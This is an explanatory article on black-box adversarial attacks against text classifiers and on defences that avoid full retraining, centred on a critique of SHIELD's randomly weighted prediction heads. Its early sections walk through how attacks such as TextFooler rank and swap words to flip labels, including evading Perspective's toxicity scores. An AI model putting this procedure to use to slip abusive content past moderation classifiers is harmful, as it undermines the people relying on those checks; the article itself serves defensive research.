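# Defending text classifiers against several kinds of black-box attack without retraining them

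## How black-box attacks on text classifiers work, and what counts as retraining

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and return a score for each category. An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier puts it in a different category but a human reader would not. The alteration may be a misspelling, a synonym or a paraphrase. One common defence is to retrain the classifier with altered texts among its examples. Another group of defences leaves most or all of the trained classifier (the base model) unchanged and aims to work against several kinds of alteration at once, including kinds that nobody anticipated.

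Attacks on text classifiers can disrupt comment moderation. Perspective, a free service from Google's unit Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day and that the New York Times used its scores to decide which comments human moderators should review first. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) misspelled a few words in an abusive comment and changed Perspective's score from 92% toxic to 78% non-toxic. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

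An outsider who attacks such a service works in the black-box setting. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a setting where the attacker does not know the model's architecture, its training data or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can only submit texts and read the predicted label and confidence scores. Each submission is one query. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, consider this the more realistic setting because companies run their classifiers on their own servers. Since the attacker cannot use the weights to calculate which words matter most to the prediction, they have to find those words by trial.

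### The attack loop

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, shows the procedure plainly. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The pasta was delicious and the waiter friendly" as positive, with a score of 0.96. The attacker deletes one word at a time and submits each shortened text. The importance score of a word *w* is the fall that its deletion causes:

$$I(w) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

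Here *X* is the text, *Y* the correct label and *F_Y* the model's score for that label. If the deletion alone changes the label, Jin and colleagues also add the rise in the new label's score, which pushes the word up the list. The attacker then takes the words in order of importance and tries replacements for each. With invented scores, the whole run looks like this:

| Query | Text submitted | Score for "positive" |
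|---|---|---|
| 1 | the original review | 0.96 |
| 2–5 | without "the", "was", "and" or the second "the" | 0.96 each time |
| 6 | without "pasta" | 0.95 |
| 7 | without "waiter" | 0.94 |
| 8 | without "friendly" | 0.78 |
| 9 | without "delicious" | 0.61 |
| 10–12 | "tasty", "delectable" or "flavoursome" for "delicious" | 0.93, 0.85, 0.64 |
| 13–15 | "flavoursome" kept; "cordial", "affable" or "amicable" for "friendly" | 0.58, 0.55, 0.41 |

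"Delicious" has the highest importance score, 0.35, so the attacker starts there. None of its three synonyms changes the label, so the attacker keeps "flavoursome", which lowers the positive score most. The next word is "friendly", with an importance score of 0.18. Replacing it with "amicable" brings the positive score below one half and turns the label negative, so the attacker stops after 15 queries with "The pasta was flavoursome and the waiter amicable". If no replacement had worked, the attacker would have tried "waiter", then "pasta", and then given up. TextFooler skips function words such as "the" because changing them tends to break the grammar.

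In the real attack, Jin and colleagues take up to 50 synonyms per word from a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning near each other). They discard synonyms that are a different part of speech or that, according to a separate sentence-comparison model, change the sentence's meaning too much. This screening requires no queries to the classifier because the attacker can run it on their own computer. If several candidates change the label, the attacker keeps the one closest in meaning to the original.

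This procedure tries only a small fraction of the possible altered texts. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives their number as (T + 1)^W − 1 for W words with T substitutes each. For eight words and three substitutes that is 65,535, compared with the 15 queries above. The procedure works well in practice. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a widely used pretrained language model that they had adapted to classify movie reviews of about 20 words. The attack cut its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries and changing 16.7% of the words. Longer texts took more queries, with 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words.

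Every step of the loop compares scores from different queries, and these comparisons are meaningful only if the model stays the same. In *SHIELD*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) identify this as the assumption to break. In the invented run, random noise of 0.02 in each score could swap "pasta" and "waiter" in the ranking, which wouldn't hinder the attacker. Moving "delicious" out of first place would take noise many times larger, which might also change the labels of benign texts.

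The loop also needs scores. An attacker who received only labels would have read "positive" for each of the first fourteen queries above and learned nothing about which word mattered. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, call attacks that use only the top label "decision-based", and their study of Bangla sentiment classifiers leaves them to future work. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, likewise give their attacker the confidence scores. A defence that does well against the usual attacks has therefore been shown to work against attackers who can see scores, and its results may not carry over to label-only attacks, which have to search in some other way. An operator could withhold the scores, but that would have defeated the purpose of a service like Perspective, since customers such as the New York Times used the scores to sort their queues.

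### Kinds of change and kinds of search

Attackers alter texts at the level of characters, words or whole sentences. Character changes are deliberate misspellings. Gao and colleagues turn "artist" into "artsit" by swapping two letters, "arxist" by substituting one, "artst" by deleting one, or "articst" by inserting one. This works because many models look words up in a fixed dictionary and treat everything outside it as the same unknown word, so a single wrong letter can erase the word's meaning for the model while a person barely notices the error. Word changes replace a word with a synonym or another word that fits the context. Sentence changes rephrase the whole text.

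Seven attacks recur in the experiments on defences:

- TextFooler, at the word level, ranks words by deletion and swaps in synonyms, as above.
- PWWS, also at the word level, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It ranks each word by the effect of blanking it out multiplied by the most that any replacement for it achieves.
- BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, asks a masked language model, a model trained to fill gaps in sentences, for replacement words.
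- *BAE* (2020) describes a similar use of a gap-filling model, which can insert new words as well as replace old ones.
- DeepWordBug is the misspelling attack of Gao and colleagues.
- TextBugger, the attack on Perspective, looks for the most telling sentences first and then for words within them. For each word it generates four kinds of misspelling and a near-synonym, and keeps whichever hurts the correct label most. Le and colleagues nonetheless file it under character attacks.
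- SCPNA, from *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), rewrites a sentence to fit a given grammatical pattern.

Researchers seldom write these attacks from scratch. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a software library that builds each attack from four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of changing the text and a search method. The constraints matter when comparing results across attacks. The library's version of BAE requires an altered text to keep a similarity of about 0.94 to the original, while its version of BERT-Attack requires only 0.2. A classifier may resist BAE better simply because BAE has fewer texts to choose from.

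The search method determines which of the many possible alterations the attacker submits. TextFooler's search is greedy, meaning it picks the best replacement for one word, then moves to the next and never revisits a choice. A genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, changes a random word in each, combines the more successful ones and repeats. Template search paraphrases the text using fixed sentence patterns instead of replacing words one by one. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) ran SCPNA's paraphrasing network with its ten fixed patterns, submitted all the resulting paraphrases, and kept the one that confused the classifier most while still meaning the same as the original.

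Of the 14 attacks that Le and colleagues collected from the years 2018 to 2020, ten use greedy search and three use a genetic or related method. The remaining attack, SCPNA, uses templates and is the only one that does not refine its text step by step, so a defence that works by misleading the search has little search to mislead. An attacker could even run SCPNA without scores, by submitting every paraphrase and keeping any that changes the label.

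Yoo and colleagues compared search methods while holding the permitted changes constant. Against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, with synonyms from WordNet, greedy search with deletion ranking succeeded 54.3% of the time and needed 238 queries on average. The genetic algorithm succeeded 62.1% of the time with 8,257 queries, and particle swarm optimisation, which also evolves a population of texts, succeeded 74.9% of the time with 28,971. Greedy attacks dominate because they achieve most of the success with a small fraction of the queries.

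When Yoo and colleagues took the words in random order but still chose each replacement by its score, the attack succeeded 53.9% of the time, about as often as with the importance ranking, and used half as many queries. The order mattered more with substitutes from HowNet, another lexical database, where the attack succeeded 72.3% of the time in random order and 91.9% with deletion ranking. Still, a defence that disrupted only the importance scores might leave attacks largely effective, so it also has to disrupt the scores used to choose replacements.

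### Measuring attacks and defences

Three rates describe how a classifier performs. Suppose the base model labels 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly. Its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered texts, is 90%. An attacker skips the 100 texts the model already gets wrong, attacks the other 900, and changes the model's label for 720 of them. The attack success rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. The model still labels 180 of the 1,000 texts correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 18%.

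If a defence leaves clean accuracy at 90% and limits the attacker to 630 successes, the attack success rate drops to 70% and accuracy under attack rises from 18% to 27%. That is a gain of 9 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. Both figures are correct, but the relative one sounds much more impressive, even though the attacker still succeeds 70% of the time. The lower the starting accuracy, the wider the gap between the two figures. A rise from 2% to 3%, for example, is a gain of only 1 percentage point but also 50% in relative terms. Le and colleagues report their headline result for SHIELD, an improvement of 15% to 70%, in relative terms.

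Definitions also differ between papers. Le and colleagues count the texts that withstand the attack as a share of all texts, as above, which gives 18% before the defence and 27% after it in the example. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the attack success rate from 100, which gives 20% and 30%.

Gupta and colleagues also report the average number of queries per attack, reasoning that a more robust model takes more queries to fool. They set no upper limit on queries, which is the hardest test for a defence. A cap would raise accuracy under attack without any change to the model, so any result obtained under a cap needs to be reported with that cap.

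### Adversarial training and its blind spots

The standard defense is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked texts as well as clean ones. In Morris and colleagues' library, the model first trains on clean data for a number of epochs (passes through the training set). An attack chosen by the user then alters every training text, the model trains on the altered versions, and the library periodically regenerates them to target the model's current weaknesses. Instead of using attacked texts, another variant shifts the word vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error.

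Morris and colleagues tried their version on an LSTM, an older and smaller type of neural network than BERT, trained on 3,000 sentences from movie reviews. The table gives its accuracy on clean texts and under three attacks. The last column shows accuracy under a misspelling attack by Pruthi and colleagues, which was not used in training any of these models.

| Training | Clean | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Pruthi |
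|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts only | 77.30% | 23.46% | 2.23% | 59.01% |
| DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | 76.38% | 35.07% | 4.78% | 57.08% |
| DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.16% | 44.74% | 13.42% | 58.28% |
| TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.85% | 40.09% | 29.63% | 52.60% |

Training the model against DeepWordBug for twenty epochs raised its accuracy under that attack by almost 12 points. Under TextFooler, its accuracy more than doubled but rose by only two and a half points, and stayed near zero. Its accuracy fell slightly under the other misspelling attack, even though that attack scrambles letters like DeepWordBug does.

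Training against TextFooler, however, helped under DeepWordBug even more than 20 epochs of training against DeepWordBug did, though it lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. These results come from a single small model, and the table gives no basis for predicting which attack's training would carry over to which other attack.

Because of that unpredictability, each new attack may require another round of training. The model has learned from the alterations one attack produces, and another attack may produce different ones. To cover the new attack, the owner has to run it over the training texts, which takes many queries per text, and then train again. Covering many attacks from the start helps only somewhat. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Bangla classifiers on examples from all their attack families, BAE still succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 56.2% after training on paraphrases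 alone. They did not report success rates for the same models without adversarial training, so the full benefit is unknown.

### What "without retraining" can mean

Defences that promise to avoid this cycle train different things, and ask for different kinds of access to the base model.

Some defenses require no training. RTD-Guard, a method by Zhu and colleagues, uses an unmodified existing language model to pick out words that look like substitutions, hides them, and checks how much the classifier's score changes. The classifier's owner still needs some example texts to decide how large a change should count as suspicious.

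SHIELD replaces the model's last layer, which turns its internal representation of a text into scores, with several randomly weighted prediction heads. It trains only this new layer and keeps the model's other weights frozen (unchanged). Other defences train only adapters, which are small sets of weights added inside the frozen model. Both approaches require access to the model's internals.

Another option is to train a separate model and put it in front of the classifier. ATINTER, by Gupta and colleagues, rewrites each text before the classifier processes it. The classifier does not change, and could even belong to another company. Gupta and colleagues trained the rewriter on texts that TextFooler had altered.

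Researchers disagree about whether a new last layer counts as retraining. Le and colleagues contrast SHIELD with defences that "require re-training the models from scratch", which they stress takes a lot of time and computation for models of BERT's size. Gupta and colleagues class both SHIELD and adversarial training as methods that "require model retraining", and object that using either on another model or dataset means training the classifier again.

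The two groups agree on what SHIELD does. Le and colleagues write that it "re-trains only the last layer", and Gupta and colleagues describe it elsewhere in their paper as patching only that layer. They disagree about how much retraining one layer matters. Le and colleagues have in mind an owner who has already paid to train a large model and wants to protect it cheaply, for whom retraining one layer instead of all of them makes a substantial difference. The objection from Gupta and colleagues has more force for someone who runs many classifiers, and most of all for someone who can only use a classifier through another company's interface and cannot replace even one layer.

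## SHIELD: replacing a classifier's last layer with randomly weighted experts

SHIELD defends a classifier by replacing only its last layer. Le and colleagues designed the new layer to compute scores differently from one query to the next, which violates the attacker's assumption that the model stays the same.

A company could get a similar effect by training five BERT classifiers and picking one at random for each query, but it would have to train and store five large models. Le and colleagues borrow a less demanding idea from software engineering, where a patch repairs one part of a program and leaves the rest alone. They published the method in 2022 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and applied it to BERT and older kinds of network.

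### From one prediction head to five

In a classifier built on BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, the prediction head receives a text representation made up of 768 numbers. SHIELD discards this head and trains K new ones on top of the frozen model, each receiving the same 768 numbers. Le and colleagues use K = 5.

SHIELD combines its five heads with a mixture of experts. In this design, the heads are called experts, and a small additional component, the gate, computes from each input how much weight each expert should get, so different experts can matter for different texts. Averaging the experts' scores would be the simplest method, but experts that learn from the same representation and the same labels tend to become near copies of one another, and then it hardly matters which of them the classifier uses.

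Write *z* for the representation and *h_j(z)* for the scores from head *j*. The classifier's output is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j\, w_j\, h_j(z)$$

The number *w_j* expresses how much the gate relies on head *j* for this text. The number *α_j* lies between 0 and 1 and is partly random. It sets how much of *w_j* counts for this query. The gate computes all the *w* values at once, as a linear function of the heads' scores and the representation:

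$$w = W^{\top}\,[\,h_1(z), \ldots, h_K(z),\, z\,] + b$$

The gate learns the weights *W* and *b* in training. With two labels, five heads produce 10 scores, so the gate has 10 + 768 = 778 inputs. It needs 778 weights for each of the five heads plus five constants, or 778 × 5 + 5 = 3,895 parameters, compared with about 110 million in BERT-base.

The gate takes every head's scores as input, so all five heads have to run on every query. Large language models with mixtures of experts usually choose a few experts first and run only those, which saves computation. SHIELD can't save computation this way, but its heads are tiny compared with the model beneath them.

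The random part enters through *α*:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{w + g}{\tau}\right)$$

The vector *g* contains fresh random noise for each head, and *τ* is a setting called the temperature. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger shares.

The classifier's output therefore varies for two reasons. The *w* values depend on the text, so changing a word can change the mix of experts, and the noise makes the scores differ even for identical texts. Only the noise breaks the attacker's assumption. Without it, the classifier would be a fixed function, perhaps with a more irregular response to small changes, and the attacker could compare its scores across queries as before.

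### Gumbel noise and temperature

The noise in SHIELD follows the Gumbel distribution. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) gives the recipe: draw a number *u* at random between 0 and 1 and compute

$$g = -\log(-\log u)$$

A draw of *u* = 0.5 gives 0.37, a draw of 0.05 gives −1.10, and a draw of 0.95 gives 2.97. The distribution is lopsided, so a large boost is more likely than an equally large reduction.

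In the Gumbel-max trick, a program adds separate Gumbel noise to each head's *w* and picks the head with the largest sum. Each head's probability of selection then depends only on the *w* values and is easy to calculate.

SHIELD uses a softer version, the Gumbel-softmax, in which every head gets a share and the temperature controls how unequal the shares are. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) explains that as the temperature approaches zero, one option gets the whole share, as in a random pick, and as the temperature rises without limit, the shares become equal.

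The soft version makes it possible to train the gate. Under a hard pick, a tiny change to the gate's weights would nearly always leave the same head on top, so the training procedure would have no information about which way to adjust the choice. With soft shares, a tiny change to the weights moves every share a little. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) discusses the Gumbel-softmax as a way to train models that contain a discrete choice. SHIELD also has to keep the noise on after training, because the noise makes the answers to repeated queries differ.

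### Two queries with the same text

This example uses invented numbers and three heads instead of five. The text is the film review "The plot was dull but the music charming", and its correct label is negative. Head 1 favours negative, head 2 favours positive, and head 3 is almost undecided. The temperature is 0.1. An attacker submits the review twice.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
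| Scores (negative, positive) | (2.0, 0.5) | (0.4, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.0) |
| *w* | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Noise, query A | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| *w* + noise, query A | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| *α*, query A | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Noise, query B | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| *w* + noise, query B | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| *α*, query B | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

In query A, head 1 has the largest sum. Dividing the sums by 0.1 increases its lead over head 2 from 0.7 to 7, so softmax gives head 1 almost the entire share. The output is about one third of 2.0 × (2.0, 0.5), or (1.33, 0.33). A final softmax converts this to a score of 0.73 for "negative".

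In query B, the noise puts head 2 ahead by the same margin. The output is (0.13, 0.53) and the score for "negative" is 0.40, so the label is positive. None of the noise values is unusual. For instance, the 1.2 that raised head 2 comes from *u* = 0.74.

The score has fallen by 0.33 with no change to the text. If the attacker had deleted "plot" before query B, and the deletion had not affected any of the three heads' scores or the gate's values, the attacker would still have computed an importance score of 0.33 for "plot". In the invented attack on the restaurant review, "delicious" had an importance score of 0.35, so noise of this size can push an irrelevant word to the top of the attacker's list. It can also mislead the attacker about which replacement to keep.

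The temperature determines how strongly the noise affects the score. At *τ* = 1, the same two noise vectors give scores for "negative" of 0.62 and 0.52, so the label stays negative with both. At a very high temperature, each of the three heads gets a share of one third whatever the noise, so the score settles at 0.55 and SHIELD becomes a fixed model again.

Random labels can also help the attacker. At a temperature near zero, this review comes out positive whenever the noise selects head 2, which happens in about 23% of queries. An attacker who tries ten changes, none of which affects the heads or the gate, has a 93% chance of seeing "positive" at least once. Attack software that stops at the first wrong label would record a success, even though the same altered text would usually come out negative if resubmitted.

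This problem arises only when the heads disagree about the label. If all the heads favour "negative" with different strengths, and their *w* values are positive, the noise changes the score without changing the label. A greedy attack relies on accurate scores, so differences in strength are enough to mislead it. Ideally, then, the experts would agree on the labels of unaltered texts and differ in how they respond to changed words.

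Multiplying by *w_j* also makes the score less confident when the selected head has a low *w*, because at a low temperature the classifier uses nearly the full value of that *w*. If the noise selected head 3, with its *w* of 0.5, the score for "negative" would be only 0.51. The linear formula for the gate can even produce a negative *w*, which would reverse the head's preference between the two labels. These errors remain possible, although the noise seldom selects a head whose *w* is far below the others and training penalises the errors that result.

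### Does a small temperature preserve the ranking of the experts?

The published formula does not support Le and colleagues' claim that a small temperature preserves the ranking of the experts. Preserving the ranking would let SHIELD vary its scores while still relying mostly on the heads that the gate rates highest for the text.

The temperature cannot affect the ranking, because the formula adds the noise to *w* before dividing by *τ*, and dividing numbers by the same positive value leaves their order unchanged. In query B, head 2 comes first at a temperature of 0.1 and also at 1, where the shares are 0.28, 0.57 and 0.14. A small temperature preserves the ranking of *w* + *g*, in which the noise has already rearranged the experts. It also gives nearly the whole share to the top head, so a mistaken ranking has the most effect when the temperature is small.

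How often the noise changes the top expert follows from the Gumbel distribution. The probability that *w_i* + *g_i* falls below some value *x* is exp(−e^(w_i − x)). For head *j* to win with a sum of *x*, every other head's sum must fall below *x*. Multiplying the density of head *j*'s sum at *x* by those probabilities, and integrating over all values of *x*, gives

$$P(j\text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{w_j - x}\exp\!\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_i e^{w_i}\Big)\,dx = \frac{e^{w_j}}{\sum_i e^{w_i}}$$

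The right-hand side is softmax(*w*), which does not depend on the temperature. For *w* = (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), the probabilities are about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the gate's top-scored head fails to rank first in 37% of queries. The full ranking of the three heads holds in only 39% of queries, because head 2 must also rank above head 3, which happens 62% of the time when head 1 is first.

The ranking is stable only when the gaps between the *w* values are large. The next table gives the probability that the best head still ranks first, for different leads over the other heads. The last column is for SHIELD's five heads, with the other four tied.

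| Lead in *w* | One rival | Four tied rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% |
| 3 | 95% | 83% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |

These figures come from the published equations, not from measurements of a trained SHIELD model, and they hold only if the software follows the printed formula. If the program divided *w* by the temperature before adding the noise, the selection probabilities would be softmax(*w*/*τ*). In the example, head 1 would then win more than 99.99% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Le and colleagues' claim would be correct for that version, but the classifier would have almost no randomness left. Le lists a public GitHub repository of Python code for SHIELD, and the line that computes *α* there would show which version the software uses.

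Under the printed formula, the amount of randomness depends on what the gate learns. If one head is clearly best for a certain kind of text, the classifier risks an error whenever the noise selects another head, and training can reduce those errors by widening the gap between the *w* values. The gate learns from classification errors alone, so training does not reward it for keeping the gaps small. A trained SHIELD model could end up close to a fixed classifier on some texts and highly random on others, even though the temperature is the same for all of them. Measuring how much a given model varies would require examining the gaps in *w* or submitting the same texts repeatedly and counting the changes.

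### Choosing heads that rely on different words

The noise has little effect if every head responds to a text in the same way. If all five heads were identical and had equal *w* values, the random shares would always add up to the same output. SHIELD therefore includes a procedure for making the heads different.

Le and colleagues give each head three candidate networks, one of which is selected through training. Each candidate has a selection value, *β*. During training, a head's output is a blend of its candidates' outputs, with shares set by a softmax over their *β* values. For example, *β* values of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5 give shares of about 60%, 27% and 13%. After training, SHIELD keeps only the candidate with the highest value. Like the soft shares in the gate, the blend allows the choice to be adjusted gradually during training.

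Researchers normally use this kind of architecture search to find the most accurate network. SHIELD also uses it to find heads that depend on different parts of the text. To measure what each head depends on, SHIELD calculates the error that the head would make on its own, then the gradient of that error with respect to the word embeddings, the word vectors in the model's first layer. The gradient shows how much a small shift in each word's vector would change the head's error.

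In the review about the dull plot and the charming music, a head that relies on "dull" would have a large gradient at that word, and a head that relies on "charming" would have one at "charming". SHIELD pushes the heads' gradients apart by adding a loss (a quantity that training tries to make small) that is high when two heads have similar gradients. The hope is that replacing "dull" with a synonym then hurts some heads much more than others.

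Training alternates between two steps:

- The program holds the *β* values fixed and adjusts the candidate networks and the gate so that the classifier makes fewer errors.
- The program holds the networks and the gate fixed and adjusts the *β* values, now with the gradient loss included. A setting of *γ* = 0.5 determines how heavily the gradient loss counts.

The gradient loss therefore acts directly only on the *β* values. Five heads with three candidates each have 15 of these values, and the final choice is one of 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The loss can select the candidates that differ most, but it can only indirectly affect the weights inside them. A candidate with a larger share of the blend has more effect on the output, so it receives stronger corrections in the other step. This is a weaker push towards specialisation than the word "expert" might suggest.

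Gradients also don't fully predict how a head will respond to an attack. A gradient describes the effect of a very small shift in a word's vector, but replacing "dull" with "tedious" shifts the vector much further. Two heads can therefore have different gradients at the original text and still both fail on the altered text.

The shared representation also limits the heads, which can only weigh the information it contains in different ways. If a misspelling turns "dull" into an unknown word and the frozen base model loses the word's meaning, the 768 numbers no longer contain that meaning and no head can recover it. SHIELD's protection therefore has to come mainly from making such alterations harder to find.

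### Few trained weights, but full passes through the model

SHIELD trains very few weights compared with the base model. If it used only the classification loss, training would take very little computation. The owner could run each training text through the frozen model once, store the resulting 768 numbers, and train the heads and the gate on those numbers without running the base model again.

The program can't use this shortcut when it adjusts the *β* values, because of the gradient loss. To measure how much each of the five heads depends on each word, it has to calculate a separate gradient for each head, working backwards from the head's error through every layer of the base model to the word embeddings. It has to do this even though the base model's weights don't change.

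Training SHIELD also requires double backpropagation, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary training calculates the gradient of an error once and uses it to adjust the weights. SHIELD's loss itself depends on gradients, so the program must also calculate how those gradients would change if the *β* values changed. It has to keep intermediate results from the base model in memory while it differentiates a second time, so memory use and time per text can be substantial even though SHIELD trains few weights.

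Comparing the heads' gradients at the 768-number representation would take less compute, because it avoids backpropagating through the base model. But it would measure which features of the representation each head relies on, which is less directly relevant to an attacker who changes words. Two heads might use different features that both depend on "dull", so the same synonym could mislead both.

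The gradient loss also limits who can use SHIELD as published. The owner needs software access to every layer of the base model during training, so stored representations from another company's service would not be enough. After training, classifying a text requires no gradients, only one pass through the base model and then through the five heads and the gate.

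## What SHIELD's experiments show

Le and colleagues tested SHIELD on twelve classifiers, one for each combination of four networks and three tasks. The networks were BERT; RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text; an RNN, which reads a text word by word; and a CNN, which scans it in short runs of neighbouring words. The tasks were sorting film reviews into positive and negative, detecting hate speech, and telling clickbait headlines from ordinary ones. The researchers ran 14 attacks on each classifier, with and without SHIELD's new last layer, which gave 168 comparisons.

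The experiments ran each of the 14 attacks afresh against every model, so the attacker could query SHIELD itself and react to its scores. Reusing texts generated against the undefended classifier would have taken less computation, but it would have overstated SHIELD's robustness, because a text built to fool one model often fails to fool another. None of the attacks, however, was designed for a classifier whose scores are random.

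Le and colleagues report that SHIELD improved accuracy under attack in 154 of the 168 comparisons, or 92%. The individual figures include 144 rises, 10 ties and 14 falls, so the 154 includes the ties. Counting only the rises, the share is 86%. The figures have only two decimal places, so some ties may be small rises hidden by rounding.

Either count would be far too lopsided to be luck if the 168 comparisons were independent, but they are only partly independent. They all come from twelve patched classifiers, and a classifier that happened to train well would look good under all 14 attacks. Many of the attacks also share parts, such as greedy search. The results are good evidence that SHIELD usually helps against attacks of this general type, but weaker evidence than 168 independent comparisons would be.

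### How large the gains are

Le and colleagues calculated their headline range of 15% to 70% from each classifier's average over the 14 attacks. The first two rows below are the ends of that range, and the other three are results under single attacks.

| Classifier and task | Attack | Without SHIELD | With SHIELD | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, clickbait | average of 14 | 0.65 | 0.75 | +10 | +15% |
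| RoBERTa, film reviews | average of 14 | 0.27 | 0.46 | +19 | +70% |
| RoBERTa, clickbait | TextFooler | 0.50 | 0.93 | +43 | +86% |
| BERT, film reviews | SCPNA | 0.27 | 0.24 | −3 | −11% |
| BERT, film reviews | PSO | 0.14 | 0.12 | −2 | −14% |

SHIELD raised RoBERTa's accuracy under attack by 19 points, a relative gain of 70%, but RoBERTa still gets more than half of the reviews wrong. The headline classifier gained 10 points, or 15%, and gets three quarters of the headlines right under attack. RoBERTa's gain is less than twice as large in points but almost five times as large in relative terms, because its accuracy started so low.

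RoBERTa's result on clickbait under TextFooler is much more impressive. The attack left the model wrong on half of the headlines without SHIELD, but on only 7% with it, including any headlines the model had misclassified before the attack. TextFooler depends on comparing scores at every step, so it is the kind of attack SHIELD should disrupt most. It is also one of the two attacks that Le and colleagues used to tune SHIELD.

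### Two attacks that SHIELD did not stop

SCPNA fills templates instead of searching step by step, so SHIELD should do little against it. With SHIELD, BERT's accuracy on film reviews under this attack fell from 0.27 to 0.24. The result fits the explanation, but one classifier on one task can't establish it. The drop is also small enough to be chance, since with a test set of 1,000 reviews, two equally robust models would differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight.

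The result under PSO, the particle swarm attack, is harder to explain this way, because PSO does search step by step and compare scores. Accuracy fell from 0.14 to 0.12. The difference is again small enough to be due to chance, but even no change would be disappointing for a defence meant to confuse searches.

One possible explanation is that PSO works on many altered texts at once. A greedy attacker who picks the wrong word because of a noisy score is stuck with that choice, but in PSO a misleading score affects only one of the texts. PSO may also benefit from submitting far more queries than a greedy attack. If SHIELD's heads disagree about a text, each extra query gives the attacker another chance of getting a wrong label at random. Le and colleagues didn't test either explanation, and the published results aren't enough to tell them apart.

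### Comparison with six other defences

Le and colleagues also compared SHIELD with six existing defences. To save computation, they used three attacks here instead of 14: TextFooler, DeepWordBug and PWWS.

Three of the six are ensembles, which combine the answers of several complete networks. The simplest averages the predictions of five networks. Diversity Training (DT) trains the networks together and penalises them when their gradients point the same way, to try to stop a change that fools one network from fooling the rest. SHIELD applies much the same idea to its prediction heads. Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP) trains the networks to agree on the correct label but disagree about how likely each wrong label is. That second part has no effect in clickbait detection and film review classification, where each text has only one wrong label. Beating ADP on those tasks is therefore little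 evidence of how SHIELD would compare on a task with many labels.

The other three change the training or the input of a single network:

- Adversarial training, in the variant that shifts word vectors.
- Mixup, which trains the model on blends of two training examples and of their labels.
- A word recogniser by Pruthi and colleagues, which corrects misspellings before the text reaches the classifier.

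SHIELD had the highest average on every kind of network. It reached 0.62 on RoBERTa and 0.58 on BERT, while adversarial training came second with 0.44 and 0.45. Le and colleagues left the ensembles out of the BERT and RoBERTa comparisons because their graphics cards lacked the memory to train several such models together. SHIELD was therefore compared with three other methods instead of six on these two large models, which an owner would most want to avoid retraining.

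SHIELD's lead over adversarial training also comes from a comparison with only one variant, which does not train on attacked texts. Le and colleagues did not test a version that trains on the output of a real attack, like the one in Morris and colleagues' library, so their results don't show whether SHIELD would beat it on BERT.

Another difficulty is that the undefended models' scores vary between sets of results. Under the same attacks on the same tasks, undefended RoBERTa averages 0.21 in the comparison with other defences but 0.34 in the main results. Some of SHIELD's figures differ too. There may be an innocent reason, such as separately trained copies of each model or different samples of test texts. But the 13-point gap is as large as SHIELD's lead over adversarial training on BERT, and more than two thirds of its lead on RoBERTa.

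SHIELD's 0.62 on RoBERTa is a gain of 41 points if measured from 0.21, and 28 points if measured from 0.34. SHIELD helps either way, and it probably does beat this variant of adversarial training on these tasks, but the exact margin deserves little weight.

### Random weighting or different heads?

SHIELD has two parts: a randomly weighted combination of heads, and a procedure that selects heads that rely on different words. Le and colleagues ran an ablation, removing each part in turn to measure what it contributes. The full version did best in every case. Of the two partial versions, the one with only the diverse heads did better on clickbait, and the one with only the random weighting did better on film reviews. On hate speech, the order varied.

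The clickbait result does not fit the usual account of SHIELD well. Heads that rely on different words can make a classifier harder to fool, but without random weighting the attacker can still compare scores from different queries. If diverse heads alone outperform random weighting alone on clickbait, part of the protection on that task comes from the classifier itself being harder to fool. The jump from 0.50 to 0.93 on clickbait is therefore weaker evidence for random weighting than it first appears.

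For a classifier's owner, a gain from diverse heads may be more valuable than a gain from noise, because an attacker who learns about the noise can try to average it away by repeating queries. Averaging doesn't help against a fixed model that has become more robust. The ablation doesn't show how much of the full system's gain would remain after averaging, because the heads and the noise may also strengthen each other.

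### Clean texts, added parameters and limited queries

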